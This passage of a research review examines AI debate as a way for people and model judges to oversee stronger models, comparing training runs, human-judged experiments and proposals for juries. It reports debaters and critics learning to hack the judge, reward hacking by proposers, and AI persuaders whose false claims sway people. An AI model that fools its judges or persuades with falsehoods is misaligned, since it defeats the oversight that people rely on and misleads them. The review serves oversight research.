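All of these results depend on a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words for each critique. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every debate, because length swayed the judge. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed.

The critic has a natural advantage because it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible attack. Some advantage is useful, since it forces the proposer to write a very convincing solution. But if the critic wins whatever the proposer writes, the proposer has nothing to learn from.

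With the word limits, the game stayed reasonably balanced, though at 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debaters will learn to hack the judge in training unless something restrains them. Word limits are a crude restraint, because some subtle errors take more than 150 words to explain.

Finding suitable limits could also be harder on tasks without an answer key. A developer would notice a critic that won every debate, but couldn't tell from the win rate alone whether a critic that won half its debates was exposing real errors or fooling the judge.

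### Does the critic need training?

In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, debate against a frozen critic did no better than single-player training and sometimes did worse. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found that an ordinary critic provided almost all the benefit.

The two results may be compatible. Over a long training run, a proposer can learn which errors a frozen critic often misses and exploit them on thousands of problems. It can't do this under best-of-N, because nothing carries over from one question to the next. Kenton and colleagues published few details of their frozen-critic runs, and Arcadia Alignment's estimates were too noisy to rule out a modest benefit from a better critic. Nobody has yet published a careful comparison of trained and frozen critics under reinforcement learning. Such a comparison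 would show whether debate training needs the self-play central to the 2018 proposal.

### Two similar experiments with different conclusions

Wells and colleagues reported that debate training made the judge worse. Kenton and colleagues, whose set-up differed in several ways, reported that debate training reduced reward hacking.

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Qwen3-30B | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model |
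| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | Easy for the debaters when they can reason at length | More than a third wrong at the start |
| Limit on each critique | 768 tokens | 50–150 words |
| Training without a critic | Accuracy kept rising | Accuracy peaked and then fell |

Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the problems. Qwen3-30B had nearly mastered its problem set before training, and they think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the later improvement may therefore have come from learning to fit solutions within that limit, which would be less demanding than learning to solve new problems.

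The proposer without a critic also behaved differently in the two studies. In Wells and colleagues' runs, its accuracy never collapsed, so debate had no collapse to prevent. Debate could still raise accuracy, but the most noticeable change was that the critic made the judge's verdicts worse. In DeepMind's runs, the proposer without a critic hacked the judge badly, so debate looks good by comparison.

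Kenton and colleagues' main result is that a critic makes it harder for the *proposer* to fool the judge, while Wells and colleagues warn that the *critic* learns to fool the judge. DeepMind's early runs without word limits support that warning and had a worse outcome, because the proposer's accuracy also collapsed. The two groups therefore disagree more about how well researchers can restrain a critic than about what it will do unrestrained, and only Kenton and colleagues had tried a strict limit.

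### Checkable answers and short debates

All four studies used mathematics, programming or logic puzzles, because researchers can measure reward hacking only if they know the right answers. Debate is least needed on such tasks, since a developer with an answer key can train a model on it directly. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it much harder to see through flattery and plausible arguments on questions of value or taste, which have no definite answer.

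The debates were also very short and, unlike the 2018 prime-counting example, didn't break an argument into smaller and smaller claims. In DeepMind's experiment, the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, not whether the reasoning was sound. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so a judge that accepts the critic's objection may have to solve the whole problem anyway. Debate then saves the judge much less work than it does in theory. Because the arguments were so short, the studies also provide little evidence about obfuscated arguments. Arcadia Alignment planned to look for rules that reward debaters for splitting problems into simpler claims.

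None of the four studies used human judges. Kenton and colleagues argue that having an older model judge a newer one realistically reflects how companies will train AI systems. But their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, so they may share blind spots that differ from a person's. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' experiments came from the same developers as the debaters, so a reader suggested testing judges from other model families.

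Kenton and colleagues next want to try tasks without clear answers. They suggest training with small models and using a stronger model judge, kept out of training, in place of an answer key. This would catch tricks that fool only the weaker judge used in training, but a trick that fooled both judges would look like an improvement.

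## Human-judged experiments since 2025

Training runs in 2026 used frozen models as judges, but other researchers continued to test debate with human judges. Most judges in the earlier New York University studies started close to 50% confidence because they had not read the story. Someone supervising a real AI system will often already have an opinion, and the newer studies test whether debate can correct it.

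### Judges with views on COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) screened 650 people and kept 68 as judges for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were sceptical of the scientific consensus. They judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles.

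Judges gave an answer, went through three rounds with GPT-4o in which they could ask questions, and then answered again. GPT-4o played either two debaters or a single consultant, and had reference sources to cite. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
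| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Overall, judges were ten percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy (p < 0.01). This gap was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical judges, though the latter was not statistically significant (p = 0.2). Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, but debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The gaps differed because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges somewhat more accurate.

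The sceptics also started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges. A person's general view of the pandemic was evidently a poor predictor of whether they would misjudge a particular claim, so the experiment was a weaker test of debate on judges with false beliefs than the recruitment of sceptics suggests.

The consultancy sessions show how much a lone adviser can mislead a judge. When a judge started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the judge ended with the right answer in only 49% of sessions. Mainstream judges switched from the right answer to the wrong one in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of debates.

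Judges were overconfident in both formats. Their average squared error, which compares stated confidence with whether the answer was right, was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always reporting 50% confidence would score 0.25, so judges did only slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

### 507 people and ten unfamiliar subjects

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published a study of questions on which most people have only weak opinions. They picked ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, exoplanets and "mirror" molecules, and for each wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten pairs of specific ones. In one pair, the true statement is that a US ban on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s held back an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research and concluded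 that such flights were not viable.

Participants first said which general statement they believed, so that the researchers could recruit roughly equal numbers with right and wrong beliefs. They then chose between two specific statements, read a debate or questioned a consultant, and chose again. Each person took part only once, so practice could not affect the comparison. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant from written instructions, without any training for the role. Debaters had three turns of up to 100 words.

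The p-values below come from tests comparing accuracy before and after, except in the third row, where the question changed, so the test compares final accuracy with chance. All the p-values are corrected for the number of tests the researchers ran.

| What participants did | People | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
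| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 0.118 |
| Read a debate, before a discussion with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 1.0 |

In the headline result, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with 19 people switching to the right answer and four switching away from it. The last two rows provide a check. Those participants also read a debate and answered the same question again before any discussion began, but their gains were smaller. Across the three groups, 58 people switched to the right answer and 25 switched away, an average gain of about ten percentage points. Debate probably did help these judges, but by less than the headline figure.

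The evidence that debate beat consultancy is weaker. A significant change in one group but not the other doesn't establish that the groups differ. Their final accuracies were nine points apart, which could easily be chance with so few people (a simple test gives p of about 0.25). Comparing how much each group changed gives a stronger result for debate (p of about 0.03 before any correction), but the debate group started ten points lower and so had more room to improve.

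People who began with the wrong general belief gained most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, which was still worse than chance. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate.

Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because final accuracy was almost the same in the second and third rows. However, the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, which is too wide to establish whether the benefit carries over.

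### The choice of questions

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no expert in the subjects checked them. The questions call for a fact the judge may not know rather than a long chain of reasoning, so the study offers little evidence about obfuscated arguments.

Lying may have been harder than usual because each debater had to stay consistent with the general statement behind its answer, a rule that stopped the two from drifting towards the same position. In the debate about supersonic flight, the dishonest debater therefore had to deny that anyone had built a reliable supersonic airliner, while its opponent cited Concorde, which entered service in 1976. A judge who has heard of Concorde can settle that dispute at once. A debater trained to win and free to choose its lie would presumably pick a more convincing one. The researchers acknowledge that fixed statements test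 average performance rather than the worst case.

People who only wanted the answers would also have done better to ask a model. Five commercial models that Carro and colleagues used as judges got 84–93% of the questions right before reading anything, compared with 58% for people who had read a debate. Debate is meant for cases in which nobody can rely on the model's own answer, but an experiment should still check whether people judge more accurately with a debate protocol than by simply trusting the model.

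In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-3.5 alone with people who had its help, in an experiment with 192 people. The model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could chat with it before answering and 73% for people who also saw a short argument for each answer. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the chat transcripts from Anthropic's 2022 sandwiching experiment. On the exam questions, people who talked to the model less did better. They may have relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and trusted the model when they didn't. That strategy no longer works as oversight once the model knows far more than they do.

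### Voting

The highest human accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues came from group votes. After collecting the data, the researchers sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate, and counted each group's answers as votes. Accuracy under simple majority voting rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each person's stated confidence, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains were significant (p = 0.028), but weighted voting was right in only two more of the 72 groups than simple voting.

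Some of the apparent gain is arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If each individual is right with probability *p* = 0.59, the vote is right with probability about 0.63, and at *p* = 0.45 the figure is about 0.43. Voting amplifies the individuals' lean in either direction. Before the debate they leaned slightly towards the wrong answer, so voting lowered the initial score as well as raising the final one.

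Discussing the debate in small groups did not measurably improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose by five points.

### Model judges on the same debates

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight language models. The table covers the models without any instruction about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | p |
|---|---|---|---|
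| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |

According to the paper's title, humans correct their judgements but weaker models do not. The commercial models still ended up far more accurate than the people. They could already answer most of the questions correctly, so they had little room to improve.

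The researchers made models start out wrong by telling them to hold a false general belief. Two of the five commercial models improved significantly after the debate: Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%, averaged over true and false assigned beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 did not improve, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% when it was assigned a false belief. This is hard to interpret because the instructions asked each model both to answer from its assigned point of view and to change its mind if the arguments were good enough. A model that keeps its false belief may only be following the first of these instructions.

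The losses among the three small models came from a bias towards whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83% of the time when the correct side's argument came first and 42% when it came second.

The study therefore doesn't isolate a difference between human and model judgement, because the two kinds of judge also differed in what they knew and why they were wrong. Other studies disagree on which is better. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, people outperformed model judges in every format. In the COVID-19 study, model judges told to imitate particular kinds of people were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for real people and 69.8% for the same models without a persona.

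### What follows for training

This inconsistency matters for training because a debater learns whatever persuades its own judge. DeepMind's 2026 runs showed that debate can slow reward hacking when a particular Gemini model judges mathematics, but they don't show that people would have rewarded the same arguments. Even if people judge debates well, a developer can't assume that the model judge, which supplies the reward in practice, will too.

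Kenton and colleagues reply that companies will in practice have older models judge newer ones. This is a good defence of using model judges in training experiments, but it makes the mixed results more worrying. Claude Sonnet 4 judging Claude Opus 4.5 is roughly that arrangement, and debate did not help there. The debaters had not been trained to debate, so the result may not carry over to a training run.

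The reply also requires people to decide whether the first judge in the sequence is good enough, and to notice later if its successors have inherited a mistake. Where there is no answer key, that decision depends on human judgement, perhaps with help from debate.

### How far one persuader can move people

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured how easily a single AI system can change people's minds. Their four experiments covered 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first, each participant rated a British policy proposal, talked with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. These debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

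The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about a neutral subject. AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

Volume seems to explain most of AI's advantage. AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion well, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether listeners felt the persuader had made things up (r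 = 0.05).

In a follow-up 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. This drop does little to help debate training, which uses the verdict as soon as the judge gives it.

The persuader in these experiments had no opponent. An opposing debater would have the same speed and knowledge, and a reason to point out every false claim, but the study can't show whether listeners would believe it. The participants were also giving opinions on policy questions with no correct answer, so a change of mind was not necessarily an error. The results are best read as a measure of the persuasive power that debate has to overcome. In the COVID-19 sessions, mainstream judges switched from right to wrong answers much less often in debate than in consultancy, which gives some reason to think an opponent helps.

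The role of volume also gives some support to the word limits that DeepMind put on its critic.

### Mistakes that judges share

Asking more judges doesn't help when nearly all of them make the same mistake, and a trained debater can learn to steer the debate towards that mistake. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) looked for debate rules that would still work if people were wrong about a small fraction ε of questions and no one knew which ones.

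His proposal lets the critic overturn up to that share of human answers. A proposer can then win only with an argument that holds up whichever answers the critic overturns. Suppose there are 10,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so the critic may overturn 100 answers. The critic can defeat an argument that depends on one human judgement by overturning it, but can't defeat one that needs only a majority of 500 separate judgements when all 500 are favourable.

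The value of ε, the share of questions that people get wrong, depends on which questions are counted. People may be reliable on the questions they usually meet, but trained debaters may end up asking very strange ones. If ε is a share of ordinary questions, every question in a debate could fall within the 1% that people get wrong. The critic could then overturn every answer that mattered, and an honest proposer could not win. A reader raised this problem in the comments. If ε is instead a share of the questions debaters actually ask, developers can see what those questions are, but they have less reason to believe that people get 99% of them right.

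The critic also can't list every answer it would overturn, because the list would be far too long. Irving suggested saving a copy of the critic at the start, as in cross-examination, and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. A program would sample other questions to check that the copy doesn't overturn too many. The copy would need to have worked through much of the debate in advance, and Irving wasn't sure how to avoid that.

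Another reader asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. One reply was to compare ordinary judges with larger, more expert teams who have more time. Another was to raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it a little, which bases the safety margin on what is practical for developers.

A second remedy is to use several judges who make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues credit this proposal to Voudouris, Witte and Akata, who argue in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. The arithmetic depends on how far the judges' errors overlap. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives the variance of a jury's error as

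(1/*K*) × *e*(1 − *e*) × [1 + (*K* − 1)*r*],

where *K* is the number of judges, *e* is each judge's error rate and *r* is the correlation between their errors. With three judges and no correlation, the variance is a third of a single judge's. With a correlation of 0.8, it is 87%. The best three-model jury in that study was right 89.61% of the time, while the best single model was right 89.55% of the time, because the top models mostly failed on the same items.

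Carro and colleagues also found that going from three model judges to seven made no significant difference to final accuracy. When identical models had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (p = 0.022), as judges in the minority gave way to the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of seven that mixed different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% (p = 0.006). This is encouraging for diverse panels, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the models from that of the personas, and the researchers did not try voting with mixed panels. No debater in these experiments was trained against a jury, so jurors who do well against ordinary arguments might still share a weakness that debaters could find through training.

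### A call to cognitive scientists

The UK AI Security Institute had asked for research on these problems in August 2025. *Cognitive Science*, its list of priorities for the Alignment Project, treats supervision as a problem of designing institutions for fallible judges. It asks whether training improves if developers give more weight to confident raters, pool several people's ratings, let raters talk to each other before rating, or give them more time. Carro and colleagues tested how some of these ideas affect judge accuracy, but they did not use the verdicts to train a model.

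Staff at the institute have since made the case to a wider audience. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2026), in *AI alignment is a human problem*, argue that researchers have barely studied the human judgements on which alignment training depends. Besides bias, the problems they list are conflicting values, limited attention, difficulty imagining alternatives and lack of expertise. An overlapping group describes its workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, as "a call to arms" for the field.

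In its list, the institute also returns to work that OpenAI left unfinished in 2020. It calls for human experiments on cross-examination, which later studies such as Michael and colleagues' didn't use, and for tests of how much small changes in a debate's inputs alter its outcome. It also proposes running prover-estimator debate with people in the roles, for much the same reason Irving and Askell gave for all-human debates in 2019.
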